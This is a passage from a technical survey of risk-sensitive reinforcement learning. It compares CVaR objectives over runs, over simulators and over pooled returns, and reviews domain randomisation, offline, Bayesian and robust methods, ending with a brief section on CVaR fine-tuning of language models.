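The agent now receives a reward at every step, equal to the part of $r$ that helps to meet the target. If 3 remains and the agent earns 5, the reward is 3. The function $u$ is bounded, and repeating the calculation converges to it from any bounded starting guess. The remaining target can also be kept within the range of possible returns, because every run meets a target below that range and no run can reach one above it, so raising the target further doesn't change which action is best. Muni and colleagues thus recover both advantages that had made the risk level attractive, a bounded variable and a single calculation that covers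 every $\alpha$.

Reward tracking also avoids the excessive caution that Rigter and colleagues found. Actions that are certain to meet the target all have an expected shortfall of zero, so the designer can break the tie in favour of the highest mean.

Other recent work uses the same technique. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) tracks how much of the goal remains in order to minimise the probability of missing it, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the CVaR version to rewards learned from human judgements.

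Guarantees now also exist for learning by trial and error. In Chen's setting, the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and its regret is the total amount by which the CVaR of the policies it uses falls below the best possible CVaR. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ runs, the main term of the regret grows as $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs of this rate required continuously distributed returns, which excluded problems with finitely many outcomes.

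Chen removed the requirement with a short argument. When returns are never negative, a target of 0 scores 0, so the best target $b$ scores at least 0. Its expected shortfall is then at most $\alpha b$, and hence at most $\alpha$. Since the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is also at most $\alpha$, apart from estimation error. However, the main term in the bound dominates only after roughly $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$ runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\alpha=0.05$, that is 6.4 billion runs.

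## Deep reinforcement learning since 2016: the tail of returns or the tail of models

Exact methods for CVaR suit problems with few enough states to list. A simulated walking robot has continuous positions and velocities, so researchers use neural networks to represent its policy and values, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. They often train the policy in many simulators, each with its own friction or body mass, because nobody knows the real robot's exact parameters. "The worst tenth" can then mean the worst tenth of runs in one simulator or the worst tenth of simulators. Papers use the name CVaR for both, although the first guards against bad luck and the second against a wrong model.

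### Three objectives called CVaR

Let $m$ be an environment, such as a simulator with a particular friction, and let $\nu$ be the designer's probability distribution over environments. The tail over runs in one environment $m_0$ is the familiar static CVaR:

$$J_{\text{runs}}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G\mid m_0).$$

The tail over environments averages the return within each environment, then takes the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those averages:

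$$J_{\text{env}}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G\mid m]\bigr),\qquad m\sim\nu.$$

The pooled tail mixes the runs from all environments and takes the worst fraction of the mixture:

$$J_{\text{pool}}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G),\qquad m\sim\nu\ \text{and}\ G\ \text{from a run in}\ m.$$

Suppose there are two equally likely environments, each with two equally likely returns. Environment 1 is the nominal one, and $\alpha=0.5$.

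| Policy | Returns in environment 1 | Returns in environment 2 | Tail over runs in environment 1 | Tail over environments | Pooled tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 or 6 | 0 or 2 | **6** | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 0 | **5** | 0 |
| C | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3.5 | **3.5** |

Each objective picks a different policy. Policy A's return never varies in the training environment but is low in the other. Policy B is risky in both environments, but its average return is the same in each. Policy C never has the highest average return, but its return is never very low.

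In the dual form, the adversary for the tail over environments can multiply the probability of each environment by up to $1/\alpha$ but cannot change the randomness within it. A simulator's friction is the same in every state and at every step, so this adversary represents errors that persist over time and are shared across states. A trajectory budget handles such errors poorly. The pooled adversary can reweight environments and the randomness within them together, under a single cap. It can do everything the environment adversary can, so the pooled value is never higher than the value under the environment adversary. Neither adversary can give positive probability to an environment that has zero probability under $\nu$.

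The two objectives also change differently as data concentrates $\nu$ on the true environment. The tail over environments becomes ordinary expected return, while the pooled tail becomes the CVaR of returns across runs in that environment, so an agent optimizing the pooled tail remains cautious about random variation between runs.

### EPOpt and the worst tenth of simulators

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) aimed to maximise return in the tail of environments where the policy does worst. One test robot was a one-legged hopper that earns reward for moving forward and ends its run if it falls. They varied its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. In each round of training, the algorithm draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the 24 runs with the lowest returns.

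With a single run per simulator, the algorithm cannot distinguish a bad simulator from an unlucky run, so it takes the pooled tail. In the table above it would favour C, while the published formula favours B. The difference is probably small for the hopper. Returns in a given simulator vary mainly with the starting position and the policy's random exploration, and for the trained policy the 10th percentile is nearly equal to the mean. In a noisy task such as trading, the algorithm would need to average several runs per simulator before ranking the simulators.

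The paper's appendix separates the effect of varied simulators from that of the tail objective. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested each policy on a grid of physical parameters:

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average simulator, expected return | 1,710 | 352 | 414 |
| Varied simulators, expected return | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| Varied simulators, worst tenth of runs | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 |

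Varying the simulators nearly doubled the mean return, and adding the tail objective then lowered it by 5%. At the 10th percentile, variation added 940 and the tail objective added another 1,494. At the 5th percentile, variation added more (846) than the tail objective (420). Milder versions of the tail objective helped much less. Training on the worst half of runs gave a 10th percentile of 1,196, lower than training on all of them. The table does not report how much results varied across repeated training, so the small differences may be noise.

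Training on only the worst tenth from the first round made learning unstable, because a policy trained only on its failures has little chance of finding what works. The algorithm therefore optimized expected return for the first 100 rounds and the tail objective for the last 100.

In another test, the training simulators all had the same torso mass and differed only in the other three parameters. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though less well than a policy trained on varied masses. The baseline policy was trained in a single simulator to maximize expected return, so the test measures the combined effect of varying the simulators and using the tail objective.

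EPOpt can also update $\nu$ by Bayes' rule from runs in the target environment. When the target lay far from the initial distribution, five runs were enough to find a policy that hopped without falling. Finding a good policy took 11 runs, whereas learning an equally good one without a model would have taken more than 20,000.

### Risk aversion in a single simulator

Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, sought robustness by optimizing the lower tail of returns across runs. They used a distributional critic, a network that estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state and action, rather than only the mean as an ordinary critic does. The critic produced 51 sample returns, and the policy learned to raise the average of the lowest ones.

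Singh and colleagues trained policies in simulators without disturbances, then tested them with random noise of increasing strength added to the joint forces of three simulated walking and running robots. They used five training repetitions and 1,000 test runs each. In BipedalWalker, every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. In HalfCheetah, the best policy was optimized for the worst 90% of returns, which is close to risk-neutral, and in Walker2d, the most robust policy was optimized for the worst half.

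However, the risk-averse policies in BipedalWalker also performed better without added noise, so protection against changed dynamics cannot fully explain their advantage. The physics of HalfCheetah and Walker2d is deterministic, so a deterministic policy has the same true CVaR at every level from a given state. The spread in the critic's samples must then come largely from imperfect learning, and averaging the low samples is a form of pessimism about the critic's estimates. This pessimism may well be useful, but the 2015 equivalence does little to explain it, and no trajectory budget covers the added noise.

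Applying a risk measure to models is a separate design choice from training in several simulators. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) put a distribution over transition models and applied a coherent risk measure to it, using data from only one training environment. They proved that the objective is equivalent to a class of robust problems with safety constraints, and reported robust performance and safety across a range of perturbed test environments.

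### Offline learning, where the two uncertainties mix

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The optimizer's curse is severe here because a model learned from these records is least reliable for actions that rarely appear in them.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) proposed risk aversion as the remedy. Its algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a normal distribution over next states. Disagreement between the networks represents ambiguity, and the spread within each prediction represents aleatoric variability. The algorithm averages the ensemble into a single model and applies a nested risk measure to it. At each simulated step, it draws several candidate next states from the averaged model, raises the probability of those with low values, and samples one using the adjusted probabilities.

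Suppose the value of the next state changes in proportion to the state, with slope $K$. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation within each prediction and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation of the predicted means. Rigter and colleagues prove that the one-step CVaR is then

$$V(\mu_0)-|K|\,c_\alpha\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $V(\mu_0)$ is the value at the average prediction and $c_\alpha$ depends only on the level. At $\alpha=0.1$, $c_\alpha$ is about 1.75. With $K=1$, an action with $\sigma_A=3$ and $\sigma_E=4$ gets a penalty of 8.8, and so does one with the two numbers swapped. Noise can also hide ambiguity. Raising $\sigma_E$ from 0 to 1 adds 1.75 to the penalty of a noiseless action but only 0.09 when $\sigma_A=10$. In a noisy environment, then, the agent is least deterred from actions that its data do not cover.

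Two ablations (versions of the algorithm with one part removed) show which kind of uncertainty matters in which tasks. The first drops the reweighting, which leaves ordinary model-based learning with an ensemble. The second keeps the reweighting but replaces the ensemble with a single network, so the agent is averse only to aleatoric variability. The first three rows below are robot tasks with deterministic physics, where the agent learns from recordings of a mixture of mediocre and expert policies. All scores are normalised to a range of roughly 0 to 100.

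| Task and measure | 1R2R with CVaR | No reweighting | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mean | 96.0 | 87.8 | 73.0 |
| Hopper, mean | 81.6 | 88.6 | 45.8 |
| Walker2D, mean | 90.9 | training diverged | 58.2 |
| Currency exchange, worst tenth | 64.0 | 31.4 | 61.3 |
| Currency exchange, mean | 78.8 | 99.7 | 80.1 |
| HIV treatment, worst tenth | 53.9 | 41.2 | 47.3 |

Replacing the ensemble with a single network lowered scores by 23 to 36 points in the robot tasks. In the currency task, where the exchange rate is random, it lowered the score by less than 3 points, while removing the reweighting halved the score in the worst tenth of runs. The same reweighting thus protects mostly against ambiguity in one task and mostly against luck in another. With a different set of Walker2D recordings, however, the version without reweighting scored 92.7, against 92.2 with it. A single network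 also predicts less accurately than the average of several, so the last column overstates how much aversion to ambiguity contributes. A cleaner ablation would keep the ensemble's average prediction and remove only the disagreement.

Rigter and colleagues describe the method as agnostic to the source of uncertainty, because they think an agent should avoid poor outcomes whatever their cause. They suggest separate controls for the two sources as future work, which would help if either estimate is badly calibrated.

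Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept luck and doubt in separate layers. Five critics each estimate the distribution of returns. The agent then considers a whole set of return distributions around the most pessimistic estimate and maximises the lowest CVaR in the set. The set's size depends on how much the critics disagree. When they agree closely, the score falls back to ordinary CVaR. When they disagree so much that only the mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ still constrain the set, the formula gives

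$$\bar g-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ this is three standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.75 for a normal distribution. The set uses a Wasserstein distance, so it can include returns that no critic predicted. But it describes errors in the estimated return and does not identify which transition probabilities might be wrong.

The most informative baseline omits only the worst-case layer, keeping the same critics and the same penalty for straying from the recorded actions. In a highly leveraged currency-trading task, adding the layer raised CVaR at level 0.5 from 454 to 557, with a standard deviation of 173 across five training runs. The gain was clearer under a second risk measure, which rose from 1,308 to 1,640 with a standard deviation of 58. In less leveraged stock trading, CVaR rose only slightly, from 30.9 to 31.2. A simulated drone reached its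 goal in 88.0% of flights with the layer, compared with 81.8% without it.

In one ablation, Yoo and Woo took the plainest version of the currency trader and added a known technique that discards the critics' highest estimates. This raised CVaR from 154 to 476, a much larger gain than the worst-case layer gave. Both offline studies test their policies in the same environments that supplied the recordings, so they measure robustness to learning errors but not to changed dynamics.

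### Tests under changed dynamics in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent test uses a four-legged robot. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) maximised expected return subject to a lower limit on CVaR. They trained policies at five levels of $\alpha$, plus a risk-neutral baseline using the standard algorithm PPO. All the policies trained on flat ground with the same domain randomisation, in which the simulator's joint stiffness, joint damping and sensor noise varied randomly. The returns reflect both chance and differences in simulator parameters, so the CVaR constraint applies to the tail of the pooled returns.

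Zeng and Dixit then tested the policies in eight changed settings, with ten training repetitions per level:

- Lower levels did better with drifting sensors, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. With drift and delay, the policy at $\alpha=0.05$ earned nearly twice the baseline's mean and CVaR.
- The policy at $\alpha=0.25$ did best with changed friction and with stale observations.
- The risk-neutral baseline did best on a slope and with changed joint stiffness.

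Training also randomised joint stiffness, and risk aversion brought no advantage on that parameter, even though the test range was much wider than the training range.

On a real robot, the success rate on a ramp was 30% for the baseline, 70% at $\alpha=0.25$ and 55% at $\alpha=0.05$. On turf with hidden soft cones, the corresponding rates were 55%, 60% and 85%. These figures are rough, and several do not correspond to a whole number of successes in the stated 15 trials. At full commanded speed, the most cautious policy sometimes stopped moving forward.

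No value of $\alpha$ performed best on every terrain, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot try three of the policies and choose the one with the highest average return. On flat ground and the ramp, it found the best policy within about two minutes. On the turf, it ruled out the $\alpha=0.05$ policy, which stayed upright most often, because that policy earned less reward per second.

*Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing training simulators from the same random distribution. One method weighted all the sampled simulators equally, and another trained only on the worst fraction, the tail over environments. In the robot-control tasks, training on the worst fraction did poorly on average and even in the hardest simulators. Qu and colleagues suggest that training on so narrow a set makes the method explore too little and get stuck on difficult cases. Their own method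 predicts which simulators will be hard and picks a set that is both hard and diverse. In the worst tenth of simulators, it beat equal weighting by at least 8% on every robot task and by 73% on a lunar-landing game. Its performance also fell the least when the game's parameter moved outside the training range.

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) instead generate the bad runs. They cite the 2015 equivalence as the reason to expect robustness from CVaR. They train a diffusion model, a network that produces whole runs by gradually removing noise, and steer it towards low returns. They report better performance than existing robust methods when physical parameters change. The steering weight is approximately $e^{-cG}$ for some constant $c$, which is the tilt for exponential utility, not CVaR. They tune the steering to respect CVaR's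 cap, but the generated runs may also come from parts of the environment that the agent has never explored. This would expose the policy to more varied dynamics as well as worse luck, and separating the two effects requires a comparison with the same diffusion model without steering.

Training on varied simulators does not by itself guarantee a safe policy. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every training simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy that domain randomisation produces breaks a safety limit in the real environment. This happens however the simulators are weighted, so putting more weight on the worst ones would not prevent it.

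### Language models

Researchers have also applied CVaR to fine-tuning language models, where a reward model scores each response and the aim is to avoid rare harmful ones. The prompt plays the role of the environment, and the same confusion between tails returns. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the cut-off from a whole batch of runs. If the batch contains different prompts, this is a pooled tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the objective of that earlier method as

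$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G\mid x)\bigr],$$

which takes the worst responses to each prompt $x$ and then averages over prompts. Suppose a tenth of prompts get low scores whatever the response. At $\alpha=0.1$, the pooled tail consists entirely of those prompts and the training ignores the rest. The averaged version gives every prompt equal weight.

Liu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution without retraining. A second network predicts the cut-off for each prompt and value of $\alpha$, and they sample several responses per prompt during training. They report that the single model performs about as well as separate models trained for individual values of $\alpha$.

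Interpreting CVaR as robustness to errors in the transition model has little relevance when a language model writes a single response, because each new word just extends the text and the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. The adversary in the dual form can make bad responses more likely but cannot change their scores, so CVaR does not protect against a faulty reward model. Applying CVaR across prompts would at least guard against users asking hard questions more often than they appear in the training data.

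### Separating the objective from the variation

To tell whether a gain comes from the tail objective or from varied training environments, an experiment must train agents on both expected return and a tail objective, each in one environment and in many. The main studies each cover only some of these four combinations.

| Study | One environment, mean | One environment, tail | Varied environments, mean | Varied environments, tail |
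|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Singh and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Zeng and Dixit | no | no | yes | yes |
| Qu and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |

On this evidence, most of the improvement in average performance came from variation, as the hopper results show. The tail objective can add protection in bad conditions, sometimes a great deal. The best evidence for this is the four-legged robot, where every policy had the same randomisation. But the benefit depended on the kind of change, and it reversed on the slope.

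A full ablation would run all four groups with the same network and the same number of simulated steps. In the varied groups, it would run each simulator several times to compare the tail over environments with the pooled tail. EPOpt updates its policy on the worst 24 of 240 runs, so the ablation would also need to control for the amount of data by training a policy on 24 runs picked at random. The expected-return group should also be trained on a wider range of simulators to test whether more variation can have the same effect as a tail objective.

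The tests should include the unchanged training environment. A gain there, like the one in BipedalWalker, suggests that the new objective made learning easier. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026), a preliminary study of one task, raises this possibility for robots that plan by simulating many candidate movements. Its questions are how much of the effect of risk-aware randomisation comes from robustness, how much comes from a smoother cost function that is easier to search, and whether the same trade-off occurs when a robot learns a policy.

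## Objectives that treat chance and doubt separately, 2021 to 2026

An agent can have one setting for caution about luck and another for caution about its model if its objective has two layers. Let $\nu$ be a probability distribution over models, such as the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from data. An inner risk measure scores the return within each model, and an outer risk measure combines these scores across models:

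$$\max_\pi\;\rho_{\text{out}}\bigl(\rho_{\text{in}}(G\mid P,\pi)\bigr),\qquad P\sim\nu.$$

The earlier objectives are special cases:

| Models in $\nu$ | Inner measure | Outer measure | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | Mean | Any | Ordinary expected return |
| Nominal model only | CVaR or entropic risk | Any | Risk-averse objective |
| Several | Mean | Worst case | Robust MDP |
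| Several | Mean | CVaR | Tail over environments |
| Several | Mean | Mean | Bayesian average |

### Two models and two levels

The four options from the discussion of model errors show what the second level adds. Option A returns 10 but may fail and return −20. Option B returns 8 or 11, and option C returns 0 or 24, both with known even odds. Option D always returns 10. Suppose $\nu$ gives 95% to a model in which A never fails and 5% to a model in which A fails with probability 0.2. In the second model, A has a mean of 4 and a CVaR at level 0.5 of $(0.2\times(-20)+0.3\times10)/0.5=-2$. With CVaR in both layers, the scores are:

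| Inner level | Outer level | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 | A and C |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.4 | 8 | 0 | 10 | A and D |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 | B and C |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | B and D |

The two levels can produce every pair of choices. If an agent merges the two models, A has a failure probability of 0.01. This is the earlier case, where no single CVaR level selects both B and C.

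Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. A pooled CVaR mixes all the candidate distributions and averages the income of the poorest 5% of the mixture. The layered version calculates the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution, then averages those results over the worst half of the distributions. If there are two equally likely distributions, and the poorest 10% in the second earn less than anyone in the first, the pooled measure averages over that entire 10%, although the policymaker's target was the poorest 5%.

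*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) isolates the effect of the outer layer in a simulated drive to a target cell. The short route crosses a hazard that appears only a few times in the data. Two agents minimise the same CVaR objective, one using a single estimated model and the other using a credal set (a set of plausible distributions). The agent with the single model is unsafe until it has enough data on the hazard. The agent with the credal set always avoids the short route, at first because the crash probability is uncertain and later because the data show that it is high.

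### A fixed model that the agent learns about

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes let the agent learn about the model during the run. Their example is an automated taxi that starts each day without knowing the traffic. Over the day it learns which roads are busy, but traffic lights and pedestrians remain unpredictable.

The true model is a single draw from a prior distribution and stays fixed for the whole run. The agent's state includes the history $h$ as well as the physical state, and the probability of moving to $s'$ is the posterior average $\mathbb{E}[P(s'\mid s,a)\mid h]$. This defines a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a much larger state. Rigter and his coauthors maximise the static CVaR of its return, so a single risk measure covers both chance and doubt about the model.

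One of their tests is a six-round betting game in which a gambler starts with 10 units and doesn't know the probability of winning. The prior has a mean of 10/11, about 0.91, but puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A loss in the first round therefore lowers the estimated probability of winning to 0.45, while a win raises it to 0.95. Replacing the prior with its mean would hide the main danger, because the chance of six losses in a row is 1.9% under the prior but only about 1 in 1.8 million at a constant winning probability of 10/11.

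The dual form shows how one level covers both sources. The adversary may multiply the prior probability of model $P$ by $\delta(P)$ and the probability of each transition within that model by a ratio $\ell_t$, provided that

$$\delta(P)\prod_t\ell_t\le\frac1\alpha$$

on every run. It can use the whole budget on the prior, on the transitions, or on a mixture. With CVaR in two layers, by contrast, it has one cap for the prior and another for the randomness within each model. The published formula lets the ratios depend only on the state and action, but as with the 2015 result, the equality requires ratios that can also depend on the history.

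The algorithm searches a tree of possible runs in which agent and adversary take turns. Its state includes the running risk level, so its optimality claim relied on the decomposition that Hau and colleagues refuted. Tracking the remaining target instead would avoid the error, because that approach works for MDPs, including Bayes-adaptive ones.

The test scores are still valid measurements. The table gives each method's CVaR over 2,000 runs, with a new model drawn from the prior for each run. The first two methods optimized CVaR at the level shown, and the third optimized expected return.

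| Task and level | Bayes-adaptive CVaR search | CVaR on the average model | Bayes-adaptive expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 0.03 | 9.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Betting, 0.2 | 20.09 | 19.33 | 17.07 |
| Car journey, 0.03 | 23.51 | 20.65 | 5.56 |
| Car journey, 0.2 | 27.76 | 20.42 | 21.46 |

At level 0.03 in the betting game, the Bayes-adaptive search hardly bet, while planning on the average model left the gambler with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. At level 0.2, the difference between the two methods was within sampling error. The difference was clear on the car journeys, where caution also reduced the mean return from 50.16 to 38.33.

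### Entropic risk in both layers

Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, applied entropic risk to both layers with the same parameter. The name stands for "risk-averse soft-robust", where "soft-robust" means averse to risk over a distribution of models instead of guarding against the worst one. The two layers then merge:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta\bigl(\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G\mid P)\bigr)=-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta G}\mid P]\bigr]=\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G).$$

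The dual form of exponential utility penalizes the adversary at the same rate for changing the distribution over models as for changing the probabilities within a model.

Hau and colleagues also assume that nature redraws the model independently at every step. Each draw then affects only one transition, so only the average probabilities $\bar P$ matter, and the agent can plan with

$$v_t(s)=\max_a\mathrm{ERM}_{\theta\gamma^t}\bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma v_{t+1}(s')\bigr),\qquad s'\sim\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

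Dynamic programming works again, and the optimal policy depends only on the state and the time. When discounted rewards continue forever, the agent can switch to the risk-neutral policy after $T'$ steps, because its risk aversion has faded by then. The loss from switching shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{2T'}$, compared with $\gamma^{T'}$ for switching to an arbitrary policy.

Using the same parameter in both layers removes the distinction between chance and doubt. Two posteriors with the same mean give the same policy, however much their spreads differ, so Ellsberg's two urns still score the same, as they do under ordinary exponential utility. Separating the two uncertainties requires different parameters. Suppose the inner measure is the mean, the outer one is entropic risk with $\theta=2$, and the ambiguous urn is equally likely to hold 30% or 70% red balls. A bet on either colour then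 scores 0.5 with the known urn and 0.461 with the ambiguous one, which matches the preference for the known urn that Ellsberg described.

The redrawing assumption also weakens protection against lasting errors. Suppose an agent may lose 1 at each of ten steps, and two equally likely models put the probability of each loss at 0 and 0.2. With $\theta=2$, the entropic value is −2.47 if nature redraws the model at every step and −3.77 if it draws the model once.

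The same method extends to entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the units of reward. The agent solves the entropic problem for a grid of values of $\theta$ and picks the best. Hau and colleagues compared policies by EVaR at a tail level of 0.01 on three standard problems:

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
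| RASR with constant $\theta$ | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| 2015 CVaR method on the average model | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

RASR has an advantage in these tests because they score methods by the measure it optimises and redraw the model as its theory assumes. In the population problem, uncertainty about the model is large but has little effect on the return. Four methods averse only to model uncertainty scored between −8,628 and −8,874 on this problem, well below the risk-neutral method.

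### CVaR under the worst model

Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replaced the prior with an ambiguity set and sought the policy with the highest CVaR under the worst model:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G\mid P).$$

In Ni and Lai's simplest uncertainty set, no transition is more than $K$ times as likely as in the nominal model. Under CVaR, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to a further $1/\alpha$, so they combine the two caps into $K/\alpha$ and solve for CVaR at level $\alpha/K$ in the nominal model. With $K=2$ and $\alpha=0.48$, the new level is 0.24.

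This shortcut is exact for a single transition, but over a whole run the factor $K$ applies at every step. Take the earlier run of two steps, each with a nominal probability of 0.1 of losing 1, and let $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=2$. The worst model doubles both probabilities to 0.2, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(G)=\frac{0.04\times(-2)+0.06\times(-1)}{0.1}=-1.4.$$

The shortcut of evaluating the nominal model at level 0.05 gives −1.2, which understates the danger. Level $\alpha/K^2=0.025$ gives −1.4. In general, $\alpha/K^T$ is a safe level for $T$ steps, though often too cautious. For ambiguity sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Ni and Lai convert the problem to EVaR, but their derivation bounds the adversary's options without showing that they are the same in both problems.

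Ni and Lai also consider a different cap $\kappa(s,a)$ for each state and action, which the designer can match to the amount of data. They define a new risk measure for this case, NCVaR, and compute policies with a version of the 2015 value iteration. This algorithm relies on the same refuted exchange of agent and adversary, and the varying caps cause a second problem. After a transition with a cap of 2, the running risk level can rise to 2. If the next cap is 1, the adversary may then give each next state at most half its nominal probability, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1.

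Combining reward tracking with the robust Bellman equation avoids both difficulties. Let $b$ be the remaining target and $w_t$ the smallest worst-case expected shortfall. For a finite number of steps without discounting, and a convex set that is rectangular by state and action,

$$w_T(s,b)=b^+,\qquad w_t(s,b)=\min_a\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,w_{t+1}\bigl(s',b-r(s,a,s')\bigr).$$

The agent then chooses the initial target that maximises $b-w_0(s_0,b)/\alpha$. It can choose the target before the adversary picks the model because the score is concave in the target and the adversary's possible distributions over runs form a convex set. This holds only if the adversary can change the transition probabilities during the run. The caps $\kappa(s,a)$ enter the sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ directly and leave $\alpha$ unchanged. In the two-step example, the best target is −1, the worst-case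 shortfall is 0.04, and the score is $-1-0.04/0.1=-1.4$.

Ni and Lai tested their methods on the 2015 grid of obstacles, where larger ambiguity sets produced longer, more cautious routes. They report the planned routes and values but not collisions on altered maps, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness.

### Both layers at every step

Han and colleagues apply both layers again at each step. Written for returns, their Bellman equation is

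$$V(s)=\max_a\rho_{\text{out}}\Bigl(\rho_{\text{in}}\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\mid P\bigr)\Bigr),\qquad P\sim\nu.$$

For any coherent inner and outer measures, each repetition of this calculation multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the equation has exactly one solution and an optimal policy exists. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the special case in which the inner measure is the mean.

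The agent follows its policy for a batch of steps, updates the posterior, and plans again. When planning, it treats the current posterior as permanent. Unlike a Bayes-adaptive agent, it does not value actions for the information they would bring, so Han and colleagues make it act randomly some of the time. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes how the value function and the best policy change with each update in a related one-layer model.

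They prove that, with enough exploration, the posterior converges to the true model of the training environment and the learned value approaches the risk-averse value there. As data accumulate, the agent therefore becomes less cautious about model uncertainty but stays cautious about chance outcomes. When both layers use CVaR, the main term in the bound on the number of samples grows as $1/(\alpha_{\text{in}}^2\alpha_{\text{out}}^2)$, so halving either level quadruples that term.

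As with other nested objectives, the adversary's influence compounds over time. With an inner level of 0.5 and an outer level of 0.6, the adversary can multiply probabilities under the average model by up to 3.3 at each step, or by about 169,000 over ten steps.

In one experiment, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and bets on whether the next toss of all ten will show more or fewer. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a tie loses the bet. A risk-neutral agent abstains only at six heads. An agent with an inner CVaR at level 0.5 also abstains at five and seven. At five heads, a bet that the next toss will show more heads wins with probability 0.63, so its mean reward is 0.27, but its CVaR is −0.47.

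The difference between the two kinds of caution is clearer in an inventory problem. The risk-neutral agent restocks to 8 units whenever stock falls to 2 or below. With inner CVaR at level 0.5, it restocks at 4 or below, but still to 8 units. A robust method with a Kullback–Leibler ambiguity set lowers the target to 7 units.

When Han and colleagues tested the coin policies on coins with other probabilities of heads, an outer CVaR gave better worst-case results than an outer mean. But both converged to the same policy in training, so the benefit depends on stopping before the agent has fully learned the training environment. The posterior represents doubt only about that environment, so more training data would make the agent confident even if the environment where it is actually used were very different.

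They also hedged options on two Chinese stock indices. With an inner mean and an outer CVaR, the losses were 401 and 190 yuan, compared with 96 and 99 yuan when both layers used means. The standard Black–Scholes method lost 455 and 253 yuan. Each test follows a single price history, so it provides little evidence about robustness. None of the reported versions uses an inner CVaR.

### Robust problems as games

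In October 2026, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues proved in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that a broad class of robust problems is equivalent to two-player games. The agent may be unable to see the full state, as in a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The environment picks transition probabilities from a set that is rectangular by state and action, and it may pick again at every step. The set for each state-action pair is a polytope, consisting of all mixtures of finitely many corner distributions.

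At each step, the agent picks an action, and then the second player picks a corner of the set of distributions. By choosing corners at random, the second player can produce any distribution in the set. If a pesticide's success rate lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the corners are 0.4 and 0.9, and choosing each half the time gives 0.65. Latha and colleagues also construct a robust problem from any game of this kind in which the players alternate.

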